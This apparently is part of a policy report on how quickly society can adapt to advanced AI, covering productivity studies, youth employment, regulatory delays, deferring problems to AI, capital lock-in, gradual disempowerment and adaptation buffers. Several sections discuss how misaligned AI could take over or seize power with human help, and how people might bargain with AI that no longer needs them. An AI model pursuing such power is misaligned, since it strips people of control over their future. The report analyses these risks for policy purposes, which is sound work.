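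*Y* = (½*A*^ρ + ½*H*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *A* is the amount of code, *H* is the human effort at the next step, and both start at 1. The exponent ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Their estimate of 0.25 for σ makes ρ equal to −3. If *A* then rises to 2.8 while *H* stays the same, output grows by 24%. If *A* rises without limit, output grows by 26%. The equal weights are only an illustration, but they show why even a perfect code-writer might add little until someone, or some AI system, speeds up the next step.

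In four app marketplaces, the researchers found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The data leave out software that companies build for themselves. This may be a large omission, since 32% of respondents in McKinsey's survey said their organisation had built something with AI coding tools that it would otherwise have bought. The comparison developers come from a year earlier, so other changes between the two years could affect the estimates, although tests on non-AI tools gave the researchers some reassurance.

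*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a single company that was eager to change. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their output of *pull requests*, the sets of code changes they submit for review, within twelve months. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The researchers had records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and based their estimates on 564 of those developers. They compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

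Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level only in the tenth month. In the main estimate, AI raised output 1.46-fold, mostly through accumulated use rather than an immediate jump. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the estimate for older ones is uncertain. Old code may hold back AI much as old buildings held back electric motors, but the newer repositories also use more modern technology.

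Within a year, the company had adapted to the extra code, mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Programmers did not reverse changes more often, but that measure misses slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The researchers regard the company as an upper bound, since few firms are so well placed to gain from AI.

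AI laboratories report still faster change, but they measure it themselves. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, but it used its own models to make the ratings. Help Net Security reported the same month that people at OpenAI still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

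Anthropic's 80% is less unusual than it sounds, since about 90% of pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied eventually carried a label crediting AI. The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to how much it raises output. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a program to detect AI-written functions in over 30 million sets of changes on GitHub. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python code in the United States and that this raised output by 3.6%. Those data come from earlier tools, so today's effect is probably larger. The laboratories' figures support the view that laboratories adopt AI before anyone else, but do not show how much faster research is going.

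### Young workers

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), who used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month through June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment at the firms in their sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

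Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Firms hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them, and the decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall.

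AI may not be the main cause. Google economists blamed interest rates, as Fortune (2026) reported. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations:

| Adjustment | Gap for ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
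| All three together | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after rates had peaked. Education is harder to rule out. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may replace the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. Exposed occupations had also followed a different path from other occupations before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. Other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed occupations in the United States and Britain, but SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, dates the start of this weakening to 2022. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year, so AI is unlikely to have caused any decline before then.

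Surveys of employers find little effect on total employment. More than 90% of firms in the four-country survey reported none from 2023 to 2025. In McKinsey's survey, 14% of respondents said AI had helped to shrink their workforce in the past year, although 32% had expected this the year before. These results are compatible with job losses among young workers, who make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. A firm can also cut entry-level hiring quickly and without announcing it, and the people it would have hired never appear on its payroll.

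Workers and trainers have been slower to respond. About 60% of employed people don't consider training in AI tools important, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), a New York Fed blog. Nearly half of that group don't expect to use AI in their jobs. Tran found that workforce agencies in the upper Midwest were offering grants and colleges were revising courses to try to keep up with businesses.

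### Governments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists slow legislation as one of the difficulties of managing AI. It also describes an *evidence dilemma*, which resembles the Collingridge dilemma but leaves governments less time to resolve it.

The European Union's AI Act is an example of slow government adaptation. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its main requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026, but the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready. A law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as *The National Law Review*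 reported.

If AI capability doubles every four months, as recent readings of METR's time horizon suggest, the delay from August 2026 to December 2027 is long enough for

16 ÷ 4 = 4 doublings, or 2⁴ = 16 times

the starting level. A model that could complete 16-hour tasks at the start would complete 256-hour tasks at the end, more than six weeks of full-time work. With METR's slower long-run doubling time of 196 days, the increase would be nearly sixfold. Neither figure means that a hiring tool will become that much more dangerous, because the horizon mostly measures software tasks. But officials wrote the rules for much weaker systems than the ones they will eventually supervise.

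Governments move faster when the rule is narrower, as these examples show.

| Rule | Signed or in force | Duties begin | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk AI | August 2024 | December 2027 or August 2028 | 40 or 48 months |
| Illinois rules on AI in employment decisions | August 2024 | January 2026 | 17 months |
| New York's RAISE Act, on the safety of the most advanced models | December 2025 | January 2027 | 12 months |
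| EU ban on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material | July 2026 | December 2026 | 4 months |
| California's law on disclosing safety plans for the most advanced models | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months |

The waits leave out the time it took to draft and pass each law. They also end when duties begin, and enforcement may take longer. The EU took more than three years to turn its original proposal into law but only about eight months to pass the postponement. Much of the delay in the high-risk rules came from the detailed work of applying one law to many industries, which a faster vote would not have shortened.

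### Which adaptation is fast, slow or unmeasured

People have been quick to try AI, large firms have been fairly quick to buy it, and employers may already be changing whom they hire. Firms have been slower to reorganise, and few have seen reorganisation affect their profits. Broad legal protection is the slowest to arrive, though governments can introduce narrow rules within months. Premise 2 of the timeline argument therefore looks plausible for economy-wide regulation of high-risk AI, but false for rules requiring a few companies to publish their safety plans.

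Even the slow kinds of adaptation have no fixed speed. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that AI adoption differs widely between the United States and Europe and among European countries. Part of the difference comes from the mix of workers and firms. Adoption is also closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage staff to use AI, both of which managers can change.

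Much of what matters for protection is not measured well. Firms report whether they use AI far more often than whether anyone checks its work. In a Goldman Sachs survey of small American businesses, 74% of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees may use it, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The respondents had all taken a Goldman Sachs training programme, so other small firms may differ. There is even less data on whether training leaves workers better prepared, or whether regulators can inspect the systems they are responsible for. In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking firms about AI training and changes to workflows, but it will need several more survey rounds to show the pace of either.

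## Which problems could be left for advanced AI to solve?

*Deferral* means leaving a problem for more capable future AI to solve instead of working on it now. Some people accept premise 3 of the timeline argument because they expect AI to solve a problem faster and better than they can. They are right about some kinds of work. But AI may arrive too late to help, it may not be able to get the necessary people to agree any faster, and its owners may not want to use it for that purpose.

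### The case for waiting

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think advanced AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they describe how someone who believes this might argue for deferring almost every problem. If superintelligence is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, it will take over and no other preparation will have mattered. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve their other problems. On this argument, alignment is the only work worth doing beforehand.

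MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this as a general rule but accept it for some projects, such as searching for new drugs by hand. Suppose that in five years AI will be able to find a particular drug in three months. A team that needs eight years contributes nothing, because AI will finish first, but a team that needs four years makes the drug available 15 months early. That may matter a great deal to patients, but funders should weigh the cost of the search against 15 months of benefit, not decades.

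Drug discovery is a good problem to leave for advanced AI because it mainly lacks knowledge. Patients already want new drugs and companies already want to sell them, so someone will have a reason to test and manufacture whatever AI finds. MacAskill and Moorhouse also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes people's preferences, since they expect both to come late. They would still like a few people to develop expertise in these technologies, in case they affect more urgent problems.

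### Problems that arrive before superintelligence

The argument for deferring everything depends on superintelligence arriving before the other problems become serious. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect less capable AI to cause some of them first. A small group might use such AI to take control of a country or an AI company. Any superintelligence built later would work for that group, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger comes before the danger of AI seizing power by itself, because AI could seize power more easily with help from people who already had some.

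Problems may also arrive faster than people can make decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the progress of the century after 1925 taking place in ten years, with everything else speeding up to match. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. People would not speed up with the technology, and MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the whole century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

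This comparison leaves out the help leaders would get from AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that help to be significant, but leaders would still have to read the advice, decide whether to believe it and persuade one another.

Governments can sometimes postpone a problem. For example, they could agree that nobody will send probes to settle other solar systems for now, which would leave time to use superintelligence to think about how to share those systems. But they would need to work on that agreement early.

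### Opportunities that close

Other problems arise late but are easier to deal with early. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and these norms may influence how large their drone armies become. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027. The last significant one stayed in force, effectively unchanged, for nearly 60 years.

Some preparations also take years. Treaties need long negotiations, officials need time to learn a subject, and politicians and chief executives usually stay in their posts for years. The people in office when superintelligence arrives will decide how to use it, and replacing them could take longer than the intelligence explosion.

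An opportunity can also close because people find out who has won. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China might agree in advance to share the benefits of superintelligence, whichever builds it first. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of winning everything, and values a share *x* of the world's power and resources at √*x*. A guaranteed 20% is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble is worth only 0.2. The country should therefore accept the guarantee before the race, but the winner would have no reason to offer it afterwards.

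The example works only if each extra share of power is worth less than the last. A leader who valued all shares equally would be indifferent between the two options, and one who cared mainly about dominance would prefer the gamble. The agreement must also bind the winner, who may by then be strong enough to ignore it. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that such a deal is possible in principle. Their proposal to spread data centres and chip production across several democratic countries looks more robust, because it limits what a winner can do alone.

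Even if a problem is left for advanced AI, people can also work now to get AI's help sooner. Governments could change purchasing rules that would stop officials from using advanced AI, and researchers could collect the data it would need. Developers could set standards for AI advisers, so that they challenge politicians who are mistaken instead of flattering them. If AI is going to transform medicine or administration within a few years, getting its help even a few months earlier could be very valuable.

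### Steps that run at human speed

Even if AI can do most of the work on a problem, some steps may take as long as they do today. Voters elect governments every few years, people come to trust an institution by watching how it behaves, and some attitudes change only as one generation replaces another. If these steps make up a share *s* of the total time, and AI does everything else *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

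1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If an adjustment would normally take 30 years, and 12 of those are spent on steps that happen at human speed, *s* is 0.4. If AI does the other 18 years of work ten times faster, that part takes 1.8 years and the whole adjustment takes about 14. The adjustment takes at least 12 years, however capable AI becomes. The table shows how long the same 30-year adjustment would take for other values of *s*.

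| Share at human speed (*s*) | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 years | 3.3 years | 3 years |
| 40% | 13.8 years | 12.2 years | 12 years |
| 80% | 24.6 years | 24.1 years | 24 years |

These values are only illustrations, since nobody can reliably measure *s* for a real adaptation. It must be high in some cases, as when American states took decades to copy Germany's accident compensation.

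The formula also helps people decide which steps to start first. Suppose that AI able to work ten times faster will arrive in eight years. If people wait for it before starting the 30-year adjustment, they will finish in 21.8 years. If they spend the eight years on research and design, AI will do the remaining ten years of that work in one, and the steps that AI can't speed up will take another 12, so they will finish in 21 years, less than a year sooner than if they had waited. But if they start with the steps that AI can't speed up and leave the research and design to AI, they will finish in 13.8 years, eight years sooner than if they had waited.

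Political agreement can't always come before research. Voters can't approve a pension formula that nobody has worked out. But political parties can set up a commission they all trust, or agree on how to share losses, before anyone has a detailed plan. If AI is coming soon, this slow political work deserves priority over research.

### What limits intelligence

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed estimating how much AI could speed things up by asking what would still hold it back. He assumes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Extra intelligence may add little where something else is scarce, just as more pilots add little to an air force that has run out of planes.

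Amodei lists five limits on what advanced AI could do. Cells, machines and people respond at their own speed, so experiments take time. Scientists may lack data, as in particle physics, where they have more theories than they can test. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. People impose constraints through laws, habits and how governments behave. Finally, nothing can break the laws of physics.

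Within these limits, Amodei still expects very fast progress. He thinks more and better researchers could increase the rate of major discoveries in biology tenfold or more. For instance, scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. A cleverer researcher might have seen this much sooner. Clinical trials would still take time, because doctors have to wait to see what happens to patients.

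For social adaptation, the constraints that people impose matter most. Amodei says that regulation or misplaced fears limited the effect of nuclear power and supersonic flight, even though both technologies worked. Yet he expects AI to find ways around many limits over time. It might develop laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, help improve the clinical trial system, or help create places where trials involve less bureaucracy.

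Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agrees with much of the essay but expects slower progress, because it regards human imperfections and existing institutions as tighter constraints. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* makes the opposite criticism. He doesn't see how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided.

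### Whether AI could speed up the human steps

The reader's objection is fair, because the formula treats *s* as fixed and AI might reduce it. Some delays exist only because a rule requires them. In 2020 the American drug regulator held its advisory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this may have been because it must give 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Legislators could set shorter notice periods for emergencies before the next one happens.

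AI may also help people change their minds or reach agreement faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. They also expect AI to find deals nobody has noticed, and to help governments check, without revealing secrets, that others are keeping their promises. If distrust is delaying a treaty, better verification could save years of negotiation.

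Other steps would stay slow even with better advice. If AI persuaded a whole country to accept a pension reform within a week, opponents could reasonably doubt that voters had considered it properly, and the next government might repeal it. People trust a pension fund partly because it has paid out for decades, and no adviser can produce that record in a month. AI could even slow changes in attitude if it greatly extends healthy life, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could, because one generation of voters would take longer to replace another.

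AI can therefore reduce *s*, but mostly where people with authority allow it to. Whether they allow it depends on what they stand to gain, so anyone who wants to defer a problem also has to ask who will be in charge.

### Capital and fixed hierarchies

In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), the blogger L Rudolf L argues that AI could make existing inequalities permanent. He considers *labour-replacing AI*, which does nearly all paid work better, faster or more cheaply than people. He uses "capital" to mean factories, data centres and software, and the money that pays for them.

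Today, rich people and companies often struggle to turn money into results. Talented workers are rare and hard for outsiders to recognise, and many care more about their own projects than about pay. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX far outperformed it. With labour-replacing AI, anyone who could afford the chips could run as many copies of the best researcher as they liked. People with skill but no money would lose their main way of competing with the rich.

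Most people would also lose their influence over the state. Industrial countries have needed educated workers and willing soldiers, which gave governments a practical reason to provide schools and grant freedoms. A general strike would have little effect if machines did the work. L Rudolf L doubts that governments would redistribute wealth on a large scale. He cites the history *The Great Leveler* for the claim that every large reduction in inequality has come from total war, violent revolution, state collapse or pandemics.

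Nobody would have to be poor in this future. L Rudolf L calculates that if American billionaires' wealth doubled 16 times, 1% of it could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. His best case resembles a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone shares in income from AI as Norwegians share in income from oil. Even there, a person's rank would depend on what their family owned when AI took over human work. This would be a form of lock-in, because later generations could do little to change a social order they had no part in choosing.

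The hierarchy might not be completely fixed. A reader of *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that patient people would slowly gain influence over those who prefer to spend now. But Philip Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, written with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives reasons to expect the gap between rich and poor to widen. Drawing on the economist Thomas Piketty, he notes that the rich save more and earn higher returns, partly because large funds can hire better managers. If one fortune grows by 7% a year and another by 5%, the ratio between them increases about 6.6-fold in a century, and people who own nothing fall further behind. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, warn that people with few savings who lose their jobs in the transition could be unable to support themselves afterwards.

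Lock-in can reverse premise 3. In the timeline argument, *W*, the value that finished work keeps once AI has arrived, is near zero. But a rule about who owns AI or receives income from it might matter far more after AI arrives than before, so *W* could be larger than *V*, the work's value without AI. An early arrival would then make the work more valuable.

This holds only if the rule survives. L Rudolf L wants people to secure the state's goodwill while they still have leverage, but a law that depends on their leverage may not survive once they lose it. Early arrangements are more likely to last if they give many people continuing control over something, such as shares, votes or data centres, than if they are only promises. But a badly designed rule could become just as hard to change as a good one.

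### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity as a whole could lose control without a coup or a rebellion by AI. It argues that people influence economies, cultures and states by voting, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems cannot run without them. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Companies must pay workers and mostly make things that people want.

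Competition starts the process, because a company that insists on human approval for every decision falls behind one that lets AI decide. More companies then hand over decisions and replace workers. As wages shrink, ordinary people account for a smaller share of spending, and the economy responds less to their wishes. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens. Replacing human police and soldiers with AI would weaken another check on governments, because humans can refuse an order.

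Culture could drift in a similar way. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, which limited how harmful it could become. Ideas that AI systems spread among themselves would not have this limit.

Solving the problem in one system can make it worse in another. Suppose the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can still buy what they need, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

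If they are right, aligning AI would not be enough to make it safe to leave problems for it to solve. Every system might do exactly what its owner asked, but companies and governments might all ask their systems to win a competition that leaves most people with less influence.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Some objections concern money and votes. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) treats purchases as a kind of vote on what to produce, so even an economy without human workers could serve people's wishes, especially if everyone had the same basic income. In a LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a reader asks how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why politicians wouldn't win elections by promising to stop the disempowerment. These are good questions about any country where elections are still fair and many people own shares. But a basic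 income has to come from a state, so the argument about purchasing power depends on the argument about votes. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, though they are less specific about why voters would accept serious harm to themselves.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the account includes feedback that strengthens the drift but none that would slow it. He thinks a society would not slide towards disaster without major conflict, and that the mere expectation of advanced AI could provoke that conflict. This is a gap in the account. However, people have often resisted by refusing to work or fight, and AI would weaken their power to do so. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed if it comes early.

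*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks whether handing decisions to AI would be bad at all, since people are selfish and often incompetent. Aligned AI might run things better and even give people more effective control over their situation. The post also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge.

In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one author argues that people might still fail to act together even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative. In an arms race, AI diplomats might negotiate peace, or they might find cleverer ways to threaten each other. He isn't certain, and says it depends on whether problems of cooperation become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter. If they become easier, much of this problem could wait for AI, but nobody yet has good evidence either way.

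### How much leverage people need

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to ask when people would stay at least as well off as they were before AI. AI and humanity divide a fixed stock of resources. If AI makes those resources *m* times as productive in human hands, people need only a share 1/*m* to live as well as before. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that AI could produce without people. AI that cares nothing for them will accept a deal only if it keeps more than θ. Leaving aside a further condition, that people receive enough to go on working, a deal that benefits both sides exists only if

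1/*m* < 1 − θ

If *m* is 10, people need a tenth of the resources, and a deal is possible until AI can produce 90% of its output alone. If *m* is 1,000, the threshold is 99.9%. Rising productivity therefore protects people for a long time, but only until AI no longer needs them at all. After that, they stay as well off only if they can inflict large losses on AI or if AI is aligned with them. Even when a good deal exists, bargaining may not produce it, because bargaining guarantees people only what they would have if talks failed.

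Mohseni assumes, rather than derives from the model, that AI will come to need people less. If new tasks for people keep appearing, AI's dependence on people might not end. He also reports Matthew Barnett's contrary argument that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. If AI remains a tool, people are bargaining with whoever controls it, and the model then describes what most people can expect from AI's owners.

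### When deferral is reasonable

It is reasonable to leave a problem to advanced AI if the answer to each of these questions is yes.

- Does the problem keep? Waiting should do little lasting harm, and the chance to act should still exist later. Climate change fails this part of the test, for example, because greenhouse gases build up in the meantime.
- Will AI be able to solve it, and will people trust it to? Both have to happen before the problem becomes urgent.
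- Will someone who controls AI have a reason to use it for this purpose?

The table applies these questions to problems from this section and to one more problem that shows why the last question matters. The answers are judgements, and better evidence could change them.

| Problem | Does it keep? | Able and trusted? | Reason to use AI for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding drugs for common diseases | Partly, since patients suffer while they wait | Probably | Yes, companies can sell them |
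| Finding drugs for diseases of the very poor | Partly | Probably | Only if donors or governments pay |
| Dividing up other solar systems | Yes, if governments agree to wait | Possibly | Uncertain |
| Reforming pensions | Partly, since shortfalls can grow | For the design, but voters must accept it | Uncertain if pensioners have lost influence |
| Preventing a small group from controlling AI | No | Probably too late | No, that group would lose by it |

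Deferral works only if the answers to all three questions are yes, and whether AI will be clever enough is just part of one of them. If each answer had an 80% chance of being yes and they were independent, deferral would work about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

For most social problems, only some of the work can wait for advanced AI. A finance ministry that expects powerful AI within ten years could sensibly put off building a better model of its pension system. It would have less reason to put off correcting its records, agreeing with unions on how to share a shortfall, or deciding who will receive tax revenue if it no longer comes from wages.

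## Can adaptation be sped up, or AI development slowed?

A short timeline can be a reason to adapt faster, not to give up on adapting. People can choose quicker measures, start earlier, or put more money and staff into the work. They may also be able to delay the AI systems they are preparing for. How well either approach works depends largely on how soon a capability that a few companies have today becomes available to almost anyone.

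### Why restrictions weaken

Most plans for handling dangerous AI capabilities try to control who builds or uses them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* argues that this gets harder as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, by one estimate. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A government wanting to restrict that level of capability would have had to supervise all 29 organisations, and might eventually have to supervise individual citizens.

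Safeguards inside the models don't solve this. Some developers leave them out, small teams can cheaply remove them from a downloaded model, and thieves can steal a model its developer meant to keep private. Restrictions also block good uses. A model that refuses to discuss virology is less useful to terrorists, but also to students and scientists who study disease.

The paper therefore recommends adding the three kinds of adaptation described earlier, which reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread. One of its examples is a criminal who uses AI to write *spear phishing* emails (fraudulent messages tailored to particular people) in order to steal an arms manufacturer's designs and sell them abroad.

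- *Avoidance*: the company can hide its employees' contact details, and the state can punish offenders.
- *Defence*: the company can train its staff to spot the emails, and let only a few people open sensitive files, with a colleague's approval.
- *Remedy*: in case the criminal gets in, the company can keep false documents among the real ones. The government can give engineers who know how to use the designs less reason to work for the foreign buyer.

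The effects of avoidance, defence and remedy multiply. Expected damage is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the loss from each success. If each measure halved a different one of these factors, expected damage would fall to an eighth. No single measure has to be complete, which counts against the timeline argument's assumption that unfinished adaptation is worth little. But for attacks that could kill millions, even an eighth of the original risk may be too much.

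### The adaptation cycle

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes adaptation as a repeated three-step cycle in which people assess the risks, look for possible responses, and put the best ones into practice and measure whether they work. The paper calls a society's capacity to do this *resilience*.

Early information speeds up the whole cycle. For example, two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work to protect infrastructure against AI that finds software flaws, because they expected such tools to spread. But carrying out a response can take far longer than finding one. Societies took decades to adopt measures against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. The paper attributes such delays to a lack of shared understanding, weak institutions and poor international coordination. Faster research would do little about the last two, but agreeing in advance who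 will act and how they will be funded might help a lot.

A government that wants to adapt faster also has to know where it is weak. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon et al., 2025) proposes measuring three things for each country. *Vulnerability* means the conditions that make a country easy to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services. *Coping capacity* means the resources a country can use straight after an attack, such as emergency services and stocks of medicine. *Adaptive capacity* covers longer-term measures, such as training cybersecurity workers and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

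They tried the framework on Australia using public data, much of it out of date. They found room for improvement in medical stockpiles, preparation for chemical and biological attacks, and the government's own cybersecurity. But they could not tell whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined what enough would be. A single assessment also doesn't show how quickly a country can act. The closest proposed indicator of that speed is how many organisations install security updates.

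Training people may not speed up adaptation much. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, cite an analysis of 37 studies of workplace resilience training, which found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations soon after the training and 0.07 at later follow-up. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average trained worker scores higher than about 60% of untrained workers at first, but only about 53% later.

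Changing the tools may be quicker. Liu and colleagues also describe an experiment with 199 people in which some interfaces made users think harder about the AI's advice. These users relied on bad advice less often, although they liked the interfaces less. A company can change an interface for every user in one update, but it has to keep repeating a course.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposes planning around *adaptation buffers*. An adaptation buffer is the time people have to build defences after a dangerous AI capability first appears and before it becomes widely available.

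Each year's best model costs more to train than the last, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls fast. Governments can therefore track the few companies at the frontier, but they cannot keep a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, scarce for long. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

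Anyone can download and run *open-weight models*, and their developers cannot withdraw them or monitor how people use them. How far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones is a rough measure of how long a buffer lasts. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that this lag had averaged four months since January on an index of general capability.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind leading closed models at cyberattacks, down from six to ten months for models released in most of 2025. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model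 released nearly seven months earlier, at an estimated $46 a run instead of $85. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate, from October 2026, of six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

These lags are averages from a period of fairly steady progress. In April 2026, two closed models produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has seen. If the four-to-seven-month lag held for these models, open-weight models would catch up between August and November, but AISI warns that its result doesn't predict this. Attackers may not have to wait if they can steal a closed model or bypass its safeguards.

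Toner suggests two ways to gain time. Developers can hold back open versions of their most dangerous models, and researchers can try to forecast dangerous capabilities before they appear. The total warning is then

forecast lead + normal lag + added delay

If a defence takes 18 months to build and the lag is four to seven months, forecasting or delay would have to supply the remaining 11 to 14 months.

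### Which defences fit

Most of the defences below come from Toner, who says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers them as a sketch. The times are rough judgements.

| Defence | Likely time | Possible in 4–7 months? |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting who can open sensitive files | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Using the best closed models to find and fix software flaws | Weeks to months | Yes, for companies with skilled staff |
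| Stockpiling protective equipment | Months | Mostly, if factories have spare capacity |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Months to years | Only if officials have already drafted the rules |
| Replacing outdated systems in hospitals and power grids | Years | No |
| Developing a universal flu vaccine | Years, with no guarantee of success | No |

A buffer of this length is enough to deploy existing defences, but rarely enough to invent or build new ones. Governments would have to start work on new defences before anyone had built the dangerous capability, and so before they could be sure it was coming.

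Some buffers are much shorter than the lag between models. Software developers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and attackers can work out the flaw from the fix. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Here defenders have only the time between publication and installation, and could gain most by delivering updates sooner.

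People disagree about whether defenders can keep pace with attackers. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

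History gives some support to both. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have been finding software flaws for years on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, yet they mainly helped defenders, who had better access to the systems they were testing. But the change was not smooth. When malicious programs first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk because their defences are weakest.

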